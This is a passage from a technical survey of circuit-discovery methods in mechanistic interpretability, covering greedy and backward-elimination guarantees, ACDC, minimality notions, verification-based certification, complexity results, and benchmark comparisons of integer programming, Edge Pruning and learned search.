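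Even a guarantee of a large share would be weak here, because the reconstruction error is what matters in practice. Suppose the best k neurons reproduce 99% of the signal. A set that achieves 63% of that reproduces only 62% of the signal, so its error is 38% instead of 1%. El Halabi and colleagues therefore also prove, under further assumptions, that the error in the network's final output falls exponentially as the number of kept neurons grows. In their experiments, the method outperformed the best existing ones when data was scarce, using about 1% of the training data and no labels.

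The new weights have a simple form. Let x_ij be the coefficient of kept neuron i in the best approximation of dropped neuron j. The new weight from neuron i to neuron m in the next layer is

w̃_im = w_im + (sum of x_ij · w_jm over all dropped neurons j).

The kept neurons therefore compensate for the dropped ones. This is ideal for compression, where it doesn't matter which neuron does a job, but it can mislead someone who wants to explain the original network. Suppose the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, and neuron 3's output equals their sum. The next layer adds the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 and gives neuron 3 a weight of zero. With a budget of one neuron, keeping neuron 1 or neuron 2 can reproduce half of the signal's variance, while keeping neuron 3 with a new weight of 1 can reproduce all of it. Greedy picks neuron 3, although ablating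 it in the original network would have no effect on the next layer.

The score measures what information is available in a layer, but an explanation has to identify what the network uses. The score also weights every part of the next layer's input equally, whether or not the behaviour depends on it.

### Averaging over inputs

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study explanations made of input features, such as the entries on a loan application, instead of parts of a model. For a given input, they fix the features in a set S at their actual values and draw the others at random. The local sufficiency value of S is the probability that the model's prediction stays the same.

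One of their examples is a model that outputs 1 when (x1 OR x2) AND x3 is true. The input is (1, 1, 1), and any feature that isn't fixed is drawn at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. With no features fixed, the output is 1 when x3 is 1 (probability 1/2) and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1 (probability 3/4), so the value of the empty set is 3/8.

| Features fixed at 1 | Probability that the output stays 1 |
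|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| x1 or x2 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 3/4 |
| x3 with x1, x2 or both | 1 |

Fixing x1 gains 1/8 when nothing else is fixed, 0 when x2 is already fixed and 1/4 when x3 is already fixed. Because fixing another variable first can either lower or raise the gain, the value is neither submodular nor supermodular. The simplified IOI circuit discussed earlier has the same structure, with an S-inhibition head that needs either a name mover or its backup.

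Local sufficiency is not monotone either. If the model computes x1 OR x2 and the input is (0, 1), the output is 1. With nothing fixed, the output stays 1 with probability 3/4, but fixing x1 at 0 lowers that probability to 1/2.

The global version also draws the input at random and averages the local values. Bassan and colleagues also define a global contrastive value, the probability that the prediction changes when the features in S vary and the others stay fixed. For the same three-feature model, the gains from adding x1 are as follows.

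| Value | x1 alone | After x2 | After x3 | After x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local sufficiency at (1, 1, 1) | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Global sufficiency | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Global contrastive | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

Bassan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the features are statistically independent. Global sufficiency is then supermodular, and the global contrastive value is submodular. The contrastive value of a set is 1 minus the sufficiency value of all the other features, so the two are duals, like the sufficiency and damage scores for components.

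For features that are 0 or 1 and a model with two possible outputs, the proof is short. Let p be the probability that feature t is 1. Let d be how much switching t from 0 to 1 changes the probability of output 1, given the features already fixed. The gain in global sufficiency from fixing t is

2p(1 − p) · (average of d²).

In the example, with nothing fixed, switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the probability of output 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. So d = 1/4, and the gain is 2 · 1/4 · 1/16 = 1/32, as in the table. The gain is never negative because d² is never negative. Fixing one more feature replaces each d with values whose weighted average is d. The weighted average of their squares is at least d², so the gain of t cannot fall.

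These properties give greedy methods several guarantees for global explanations:

- *Backward elimination* with either global value ends with a set from which the researcher can't remove any group of features without missing the threshold. When no single removal is possible, monotonicity rules out larger removals too. This guarantee doesn't hold for the local values.
- *Forward greedy on the contrastive value* inherits Wolsey's bound for the threshold problem. With a dataset of N inputs, the set it finds is larger than the smallest one by a factor of order ln N at most.
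- *Forward greedy on global sufficiency* has a weaker bound, with an additional term that depends on curvature.

No fixed approximation factor could hold for every global sufficiency value. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, fixing either feature alone leaves the value at 1/2, so forward greedy selection cannot distinguish these features from irrelevant ones.

Bassan and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a local explanation of a neural network whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest. This is true even if the dataset contains a single input.

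Assuming independence is a serious limitation because real features are usually correlated. Bassan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the output is simply x1 and a second feature, x2, is correlated with it. In the extreme case where x1 and x2 are always equal, adding x2 first raises global sufficiency by 1/2, but adding it after x1 raises it by nothing, so the value is not supermodular. The contrastive value isn't submodular either, since the prediction can change only if both features vary. Monotonicity holds for any distribution, so the guarantee for backward elimination still holds.

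Averaging ablation scores over prompts does not necessarily make them submodular. The sufficiency and damage scores for heads are already averages over prompts, and if the score on every prompt depends on the same AND pair, so does the average. Treating the heads' outputs as input features would not satisfy the theorem's independence assumption, because they all depend on the same prompt. Bassan and colleagues also leave open whether similar results hold for measures such as KL divergence, which circuit researchers often use.

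### Image regions

Researchers who explain image models often divide a picture into regions and rank them greedily, and they have justified this by analogy with submodular maximisation. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the justification fails for the usual score, G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X), where U is the whole image and G(X) is the model's response when only the regions in X are visible. The score adds sufficiency, G(X), to damage, G(U) − G(U∖X). These are duals, so their sum is its own dual, apart from a constant. The dual of a submodular function is supermodular, so if the score were submodular it would also be supermodular, and every region would add a fixed value regardless of the others. The same argument applies to any search over model components that adds sufficiency and damage scores from the same ablations. Gu and colleagues argue that greedy ranking's success needs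 a different explanation, and they prove guarantees for a faster search under separate assumptions about how regions contribute evidence.

### From the substitute back to the network

A guarantee for a substitute score carries over to the real one if the two are close. Let C be a monotone submodular substitute with C(∅) = 0 that stays within ε of the real score f on every set of up to k components. If S is the set that greedy finds using C, and O is the set with the highest real score, the reasoning used for the sum gives

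f(S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · f(O) − (2 − 1/e) · ε,

or about 63% of the best real score minus 1.63ε. One evaluation of the real model on S shows how far off the substitute was for that set. It does not show how far off the substitute was for O, which the researcher doesn't know. If O contains strong complements that C undervalues, the error there could be much larger than the error on S. She therefore has to choose between a proven ratio on a proxy and no ratio on the quantity she cares about.

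## What can a circuit-finding algorithm guarantee?

If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, an algorithm that removes components one at a time can guarantee that its final circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit, but it cannot guarantee that this circuit is the smallest faithful one in the network. The goal here is to find the smallest circuit that matches the full model closely enough (the threshold problem), rather than to choose the best k components (the budget problem).

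### How ACDC works

The best-known removal algorithm is ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, a contrasting set and a threshold τ. ACDC removes an edge by replacing its value with the one it has on the contrasting prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

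1. Start with the whole network as the current circuit.
2. Visit the nodes (heads, MLPs and the output) in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, go through the incoming edges, starting with those from later layers and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads.
4. Remove the edge temporarily and measure the divergence again.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.

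The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total rise. If removing each of 100 edges adds 0.01 to the divergence and τ is 0.02, ACDC removes all 100 and the divergence rises by 1. Results for a small model with 1,377 edges that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions show this effect.

| Threshold τ | Edges kept | Final divergence | Logit difference (full model: 0.48) |
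|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The final divergence is 66 times the lower threshold and about 13 times the higher one. At the higher threshold, the circuit on average scores a wrong variable name above the correct one.

The threshold also affects which kinds of component remain in the circuit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, but none was a negative name mover. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 left 443 of the 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included both negative name movers, along with several heads that were not in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

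The order of removal matters too, because when several components can substitute for one another, ACDC keeps only the last one it visits. In one experiment with a two-layer model, visiting the heads in each layer in increasing rather than decreasing numerical order gave better results, although the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

The order of testing matters even more when a circuit can overshoot the full model's score. An early version of ACDC used the logit difference as its metric on IOI. During a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the full model. If the goal is to match the full model, removing a useful component looks like an improvement when the circuit is above 3.55 and a loss when it is below, so whether the algorithm keeps the component depends on when it tests it.

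ACDC can be checked against the true circuit in two small transformers compiled from known programs. With zeros as replacement values, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. With values from contrasting inputs, its AUC for identifying the right edges was only 0.68 for one program and 0.20 for the other.

### Why the 63% theorem never applied to ACDC

ACDC is a form of backward elimination, which the 63% theorem does not cover. It also does not compare edges with one another, whereas forward greedy compares its candidates at each step.

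Comparing all the candidates before each removal would not restore the guarantee. Suppose head z covers 100 prompts, and 100 other heads each cover a different one of those prompts plus one prompt that no other head covers. The number of prompts covered is monotone and submodular. Removing z from the full set loses nothing, because the other heads cover all its prompts, but removing any other head loses one prompt. Backward elimination therefore removes z first. With a budget of one head, it ends with a head that covers two prompts, while forward greedy picks z and covers 100.

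### Monotone tests

Backward elimination can have a different kind of guarantee, which depends on the test for faithfulness. Every circuit either passes or fails this test. For example, a circuit might pass if its divergence from the full model is at most 0.1. The test is monotone if enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

The test f(C) ≥ τ is monotone if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. This is always true when the score f is monotone, but it can also be true when f isn't. For example, if adding a suppressing head lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90 and the threshold τ is 0.8, the circuit still passes. A monotone test doesn't require diminishing returns either. A test that passes exactly when both members of an AND pair are present is monotone.

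*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that if the test for faithfulness is monotone, a single removal pass always gives a subset-minimal circuit. The pass starts with the full model, which must itself be faithful. It checks each component once, in any order, and removes it if the remaining circuit is still faithful.

Let C be the final circuit, D any smaller circuit inside it, and e a component in C but not in D.

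1. When the algorithm tested e, the current circuit H contained all of C, because later steps only removed components.
2. The algorithm kept e, so H without e was unfaithful.
3. D lies entirely inside H without e.
4. If D were faithful, monotonicity would make H without e faithful too, which contradicts step 2.

No smaller circuit inside C is therefore faithful. The pass takes one test per component, or 144 for the heads of GPT-2 small.

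This proof does not cover ACDC as published, because ACDC compares each removal with the current circuit instead of applying one fixed test to every circuit. The proof would cover a version that limits the total divergence, but only if adding edges to a circuit within the limit never pushed it over. There is little reason to expect that in a network with suppressing heads.

### When a larger circuit is less faithful

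Suppose three components contribute 1, 0.5 and −0.5 to the logit difference, so the full model's total is 1, and a circuit counts as faithful if its total is within 0.2 of that.

| Circuit | Total | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | Yes |
| Without the component worth 1 | 0 | No |
| Without the component worth +0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Without the component worth −0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Only the component worth 1 | 1 | Yes |

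A removal pass keeps all three components, although one would be enough, because removing any single component makes the circuit unfaithful. The faithfulness test is not monotone, since adding the component worth +0.5 to the one worth 1 makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. A name mover and a negative name mover that cancel each other could cause the same problem in a real model.

A second pass sometimes helps. Suppose the effects are 1, +0.3, −0.15 and −0.15, with the same test. Removing the +0.3 component first would leave 0.7, so the algorithm keeps it. It can then remove one of the −0.15 components, which leaves 1.15. On a second pass, it can remove the +0.3 component, leaving 0.85, and then the other −0.15 component. Repeating passes until one removes nothing guarantees only that no remaining component can be removed on its own, and it may take up to 10,440 tests for 144 heads. Repeated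 passes don't improve the result for the example in the table.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a network that XORs the outputs of six components, so two equal outputs cancel out. The network's input is two bits, x1 and x2. Component 1 outputs x2, components 2 and 3 each output x1, components 4 and 5 each output x1 XOR x2, and component 6 always outputs 0. The whole network therefore outputs x2, and a circuit is faithful if it also outputs x2 for every input.

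| Kind of faithful circuit | Requirement | Components in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks it | 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 |

In the locally minimal circuit, components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing both preserves the output, but removing only one changes it. The subset-minimal circuit computes x2 indirectly, as x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2). It needs both of its components, but has twice as many as the smallest circuit.

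### Subset-minimal circuits can be far from the smallest

The gap can be much larger, even with a monotone test. Suppose a circuit is faithful if it contains component z, or if it contains all of a_1, …, a_m. A pass that tests z first removes it and must then keep all m of the others, although z alone would be faithful. Since m can be any number, a subset-minimal circuit can be larger than the smallest faithful circuit by any factor.

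This can happen even when the underlying score is submodular. If each a_i covers one of m prompts and z covers them all, forward greedy picks z first (if m is at least 2). For any score of this kind, Wolsey's theorem limits how much larger forward greedy's set can be than the smallest set, but there is no such limit for backward elimination.

To get closer to the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*. With a monotone test, a blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full model unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If a faithful circuit contained no member of some blocking set, removing that set would leave the circuit intact, and monotonicity would make the remaining model faithful, contradicting the definition.

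Conversely, a circuit that includes a member of every blocking set is faithful, because the components outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set. Finding one is NP-hard, but existing solvers can often do it in practice.

The algorithm searches for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal leaves an unfaithful circuit. It tests every single component, then every pair, then every triple, and so on. After each round, it computes the smallest set that contains at least one component from each blocking set found so far. If this set is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because every faithful circuit must also contain a component from each blocking set.

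With z and twenty other components, removing any one component does not break the model. Of the 210 pairs, twenty are blocking sets, each consisting of z and one other component. The smallest set that hits them all is z alone, so the algorithm finds the right answer after 233 tests.

Redundancy increases the number of tests this approach needs. If any one of eleven heads were enough for a behaviour, as in an idealised version of the name movers and their backups, the blocking set would have eleven members, and a search that stopped at triples would miss it. Even testing all pairs of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 542 million tests.

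### Certifying a circuit for a whole region of inputs

All these results take the test as given, but a test on sample prompts shows only that the circuit is faithful on those prompts. A small change to an input could make the circuit and the model disagree. Hadad and colleagues certify two kinds of robustness using formal verification, which proves properties of a network for every input in a continuous region.

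- *Input robustness:* for every input close to one of the given examples, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's. The components outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero.
- *Patching robustness:* on each given example, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full model's, even if the values outside the circuit come from any other input in a chosen region.

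For input robustness, the method joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, with the same input going to both. The verification program α,β-CROWN then calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region. For patching robustness, the full network and the copy receive separate inputs, and the full network's activations replace the components missing from the copy. The program often uses approximate limits to save time. If these are too loose to certify a removal, the algorithm keeps the component, so the final circuit is still faithful but may not be minimal.

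A test that requires both kinds of robustness is monotone if the patching region contains the input region and allows any mixture of activations from different inputs. Suppose a circuit passes and we add component e, which now computes its own value instead of receiving a patched one. Under these conditions, the original circuit has already been certified against the combination of e's new value and the patched values of the components still excluded, so the larger circuit passes too.

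The condition on mixtures is hard to meet. Two neurons that respond to the same edge in an image normally activate together, so a mixture in which only one is active may not correspond to any real input.

The experiments used small image classifiers from earlier verification research. The components were neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For the other datasets, they were convolutional filters, each of which detects one pattern across an image. The following table shows average circuit sizes over about 100 runs for a removal pass that checks sampled inputs and for one that certifies input robustness.

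| Dataset | Size, sampled checks | Share that held throughout the region | Size, certified checks | Average time, certified checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

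All the certified circuits held throughout the region, which was guaranteed because the algorithm rejected any removal it couldn't certify. The more informative result is that certification required at most about three additional components on average. The sampled checks took less than a second.

Patching gave similar results. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held when the replacement values could come from anywhere in the region. The certified circuits were about the same size and took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. On MNIST they were slightly smaller, averaging 17 neurons rather than 19 or 20.

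These percentages describe worst cases. A circuit counts as failing if it disagrees with the model on a single input in the region, even if it agrees almost everywhere else. The percentages show that sampled checks cannot support a claim about the whole region, but they do not measure how often the circuits would fail on ordinary images.

In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues certified both kinds of robustness together and searched for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit from a single removal pass was as small as the lower bound, so no smaller circuit could pass the test. In other runs, the circuit was larger than the bound, which could mean either that the circuit was too large or that the bound was too low.

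Verification does not yet scale to large language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current methods remain limited for state-of-the-art models, and testing each of GPT-2 small's edges once for removal would need 32,923 separate proofs.

### Which circuit problems are hard

Faster verification alone would not make it feasible to find the smallest circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studied multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, like the MLPs inside transformers. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed.

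| Problem | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons whose patching produces a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
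| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. The difference in the top row comes from how many runs it takes to check an answer. We can check a proposed circuit on a given input by running it once, but checking it on every possible input may take exponentially many runs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it. For the NP-complete problems, researchers can translate them into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often work well.

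One of the proofs shows why finding the smallest circuit is hard. Given a group of people, some of whom know each other, we can build a network with one neuron per person and one per pair of acquaintances, where a pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are. The output is 1 if at least 45 pair neurons are active. Ten people who all know each other form exactly 45 pairs, so if such a group exists, its 10 person neurons and 45 pair neurons, together with one input and one output neuron, make a sufficient circuit of 57 neurons. Any sufficient circuit that small must have this form, because 45 pairs always involve at least ten people. An algorithm that could quickly find the smallest circuit could therefore also find groups of mutual acquaintances quickly, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

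The network in this proof has four layers, so the difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Keeping more of its neurons never turns the output off, so the test is monotone and a single removal pass quickly finds a subset-minimal circuit. But if the pass ends with 45 pairs that have nobody in common, it keeps 137 neurons, including 90 person neurons, while the smallest circuit has 57.

Approximating the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and some percentage margins are too small for any efficient algorithm to guarantee. Allowing the algorithm to make random choices or occasional mistakes doesn't help. These results do not rule out an efficient algorithm whose circuits are never more than, say, ten times the size of the smallest.

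These results also concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against this. Redundancy might help a search succeed, because more circuits would be faithful, but it would also leave the researcher with several competing explanations.

### What a binary search can find

A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find. If the empty circuit is unfaithful and the full one is faithful, a binary search is enough. The 144 heads can be in any fixed order, and each test checks whether the first k heads form a faithful circuit, starting with k = 72. If they do, the search continues among smaller values of k, and otherwise among larger ones. After at most eight tests, it finds a number j such that the first j heads are faithful and the first j − 1 are not, which makes head j a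 known breaking point. The same search takes at most 16 tests for 32,923 edges, and it does not need a monotone test.

The result may explain little. If only one head matters and it comes last in the order, the search returns all 144 heads. Placing heads that are probably important early in the order makes a small circuit more likely. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is also suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, not minimal ones, which would explain why its circuits can contain many unnecessary components.

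With a monotone test, repeating the binary search gives a subset-minimal circuit. After the first search, the algorithm discards the heads after j and keeps head j. It then searches the earlier heads in the same way, with head j always present, and continues until the heads it has kept are faithful by themselves. The proof for the removal pass also applies here, because removing any kept head leaves a circuit inside one that failed the test. For a circuit of 68 edges, the size that ACDC found for a task about completing years, this would take about 1,100 tests instead of 32,923.

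## Which search methods do better than choosing one component at a time?

Learning a mask over all edges at once has the best record so far against greedy search for circuits. Integer programming has brought only small gains, and a search procedure trained by reinforcement learning returned larger circuits than ACDC on most behaviours. None of these methods guarantees any fraction of the best achievable measured faithfulness. Even an exact solver does not, because it optimizes only the scores it is given.

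### Two ways to score a series of circuits

*MIB* (2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models and tasks. Each method produces nine circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The benchmark plots each circuit's normalised faithfulness (1 for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated one) against its size.

- *CPR*, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under this curve. Higher is better.
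- *CMD*, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match.

CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they overshoot the full model. For IOI in GPT-2 small, good methods score about 2.5, meaning their circuits' normalised logit difference averages 2.5 times the full model's. Circuits can do this by leaving out suppressing heads. CMD counts the same excess as an error. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD also penalises methods for finding suppressing components. A method that ranks such a component as important adds it early, which lowers the faithfulness of the smaller circuits.

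Both areas use a linear scale for size, so circuits with less than a tenth of the network cover only a tenth of the range. These small circuits are the most useful as explanations, but they have little influence on either measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits in the four language models. A method would score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included half the network and then improved steadily to 1.

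### Integer programming

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, estimate a score for each edge from gradients and look for the circuit with the highest total score. Because the scores are added, choosing the k highest-scoring edges would be optimal if any k edges were allowed. But the edges must form a connected circuit from input to output, and the 63% theorem does not cover this restriction.

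The greedy baseline starts at the output and works backwards, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. It can miss a high-scoring edge that lies behind a low-scoring one.

| Path | Edge from the input | Edge to the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through head a | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Through head b | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Top-k selection picks the edges worth 9 and 5, which do not connect. Greedy selection takes the edge worth 5, then the one worth 3, for a total of 8. The highest-scoring connected circuit goes through head b and totals 11.

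Integer programming finds this circuit. It gives each edge and component a variable that is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise. The solver then maximises the total score within the budget, while requiring every component in the circuit except the input and output to have at least one selected edge coming in and one going out.

Nikankin and colleagues also made two changes unrelated to the solver. They recomputed the edge scores on ten resampled versions of the training data and dropped edges whose scores were not consistently positive or consistently negative. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges changed sign between samples. They also required a minimum share of the selected edges to have positive scores, because ranking by absolute score can select too many edges that lower performance. They tested each change alone on six combinations of model and task.

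| Change | CMD better than greedy | CPR better than greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Dropping unstable edges | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Minimum share of positive edges | 3 of 6 | Not tested |

Integer programming alone never raised or lowered CMD by more than 15%. Requiring a minimum share of positive edges had a larger effect on IOI in GPT-2 small, cutting CMD from 0.041 to 0.022. Dropping unstable edges accounts for most of the improvement in CPR, but it made CMD eleven times worse for IOI in Qwen-2.5, a small open language model.

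These comparisons used validation data. On the public test data, the combinations that Nikankin and colleagues chose beat greedy on four of the six tasks for each measure. CMD improved by at most 5%, while one of the two losses was 15%. On the competition's private data, their entry had a lower CMD than the corresponding gradient-based baseline in three of nine comparisons, tied in three and did worse in three. On multiple-choice questions in the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the entry's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline.

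Nikankin and colleagues found that the solver's circuits had clearly higher total edge scores than greedy's but were not significantly more faithful. They suspect the edge scores are too inaccurate. If the total were within ε of the measured faithfulness for every connected circuit of k edges, the solver's circuit would be within 2ε of the best one, by the same argument as for top-k selection, but a better solver cannot reduce ε. The solver also becomes slow as the number of edges grows, so they tested only some of the benchmark's models and tasks.

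In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved the edge scores instead of the selection method. They averaged the scores from three gradient-based methods and a learned mask. Average CPR rose from 1.59 to 1.83 over three tasks, while average CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging therefore produced circuits that performed the task better but were no closer to the full model.

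### Learning a mask over all edges

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), gives every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

z · (its normal value) + (1 − z) · (its value on the contrasting prompt).

Gradient descent adjusts the masks on all edges together to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty pushes the number of active edges towards a target. The target starts at the total number of edges in the network and gradually falls. At the end, the edges whose masks are above a cutoff such as 0.5 form the circuit.

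As a simplified case of interacting components, suppose two edges form an AND pair, the recovered behaviour is z_a · z_b, and each mask has a penalty λ between 0 and 1.

- *Starting from the full network*, both masks are 1. Lowering z_a reduces the behaviour at a rate of z_b = 1, which is more than the price saved, so both edges stay.
- *Starting from nothing*, both masks are 0. Raising either one alone recovers nothing, so both stay at 0, as in forward greedy.

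For an OR pair, the behaviour recovered is 1 − (1 − z_a)(1 − z_b). When both masks are 1, removing either edge alone loses nothing, so the penalty lowers both masks. Each unit of z_a adds 1 − z_b to the behaviour recovered, while each unit of z_b adds 1 − z_a. If z_b is slightly larger, z_a therefore adds less per unit and falls further behind. Only one edge survives, and a tiny initial difference can decide which.

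Mask learning thus finds the same members of an isolated AND or OR pair as backward elimination. Its advantage is that a mask that has fallen can rise again once other edges have disappeared, whereas ACDC deletes an edge permanently after one test.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using prompts with 30 different templates and keeping about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
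|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | Not run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning was the only method here to do better than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of 0.69. It also matched the faithfulness of one of ACDC's circuits with fewer than half as many edges. The methods differed much less on IOI with a single template and on choosing between "he" and "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time may be good enough for such simple tasks.

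They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, using 32 high-end GPUs. The resulting circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. In GPT-2 small, changing the random starting masks barely affected the size or faithfulness of the circuits, although Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that the seed did affect which edges were chosen. Both findings can be true if the edges that vary can substitute for one another.

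*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscoGP, whose objective also penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. If a circuit includes a name mover but omits a working backup, this penalty pushes the search to include the backup. DiscoGP can also mask individual weights inside components.

On IOI, DiscoGP's circuits had 100% accuracy, while an ACDC circuit of similar size had 51.6%, close to guessing. The test put ACDC at a disadvantage because it replaced values with zeros, while ACDC had chosen its edges by replacing values with those from a contrasting prompt. The added term made little difference on IOI, where accuracy after removing the circuit was 49% to 58% for DiscoGP and 51% for ACDC. Its benefit was clear on a test of grammatical agreement, where removing DiscoGP's circuit lowered accuracy to between 21% and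 26%, compared with 55% for ACDC.

Masking individual weights can make the result less reliable as an explanation of the model. The search can switch about 85 million weights on or off, so it may find a subnetwork that can do the task but does it differently from how the model normally does. Masking whole heads or edges makes this less likely.

Researchers still use learned masks, sometimes to rank components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) learns a mask over attention heads to find those whose removal helps a model ignore distracting words, then ranks the heads by their learned scores and ablates the top 80. The scores reflect how the heads acted together during training, but training did not directly optimise the top 80 as a set. The researchers therefore chose the cutoff by testing several sizes on held-out data.

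### Making a shortlist first

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair et al., 2025) uses edge attribution patching to discard edges that look unimportant, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The circuits were about equally faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the hybrid method and 0.190 for Edge Pruning.

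Attribution alone missed some of the four S-inhibition heads when it had to produce a small circuit directly. These heads affect the output through the name movers and have low individual scores. The hybrid used a very low cutoff for its shortlist, so the shortlist included all four heads, and Edge Pruning then kept them. This result comes from one task in one small model, and the cutoff was not tuned.

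A low cutoff keeps components with weak individual scores, but any cutoff above zero removes those that score exactly zero. To measure how much a shortlist can lose, Khadka kept the 3,000 edges with the highest gradient-based scores out of roughly 32,000. When the task was completing variable names in documentation, even the circuit with all 3,000 edges had a faithfulness of only 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the version of the task. For induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, the shortlist needed about 16,000 edges to contain a faithful circuit.

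### Learning how to search

Khadka's method, MechRL, trains a neural network to remove edges. At each step, the network can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove every edge leaving one component, or stop. It chooses the edges in a batch one by one and updates its preferences after each choice, so it can learn not to remove two edges that stand in for each other. After each batch, one run of GPT-2 small measures the circuit's faithfulness f. The network's reward is the resulting increase in

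w · (1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K is the size of the shortlist and τ is the target faithfulness. Removing edges earns a reward, but falling below the target costs much more, because λ is large compared with w.

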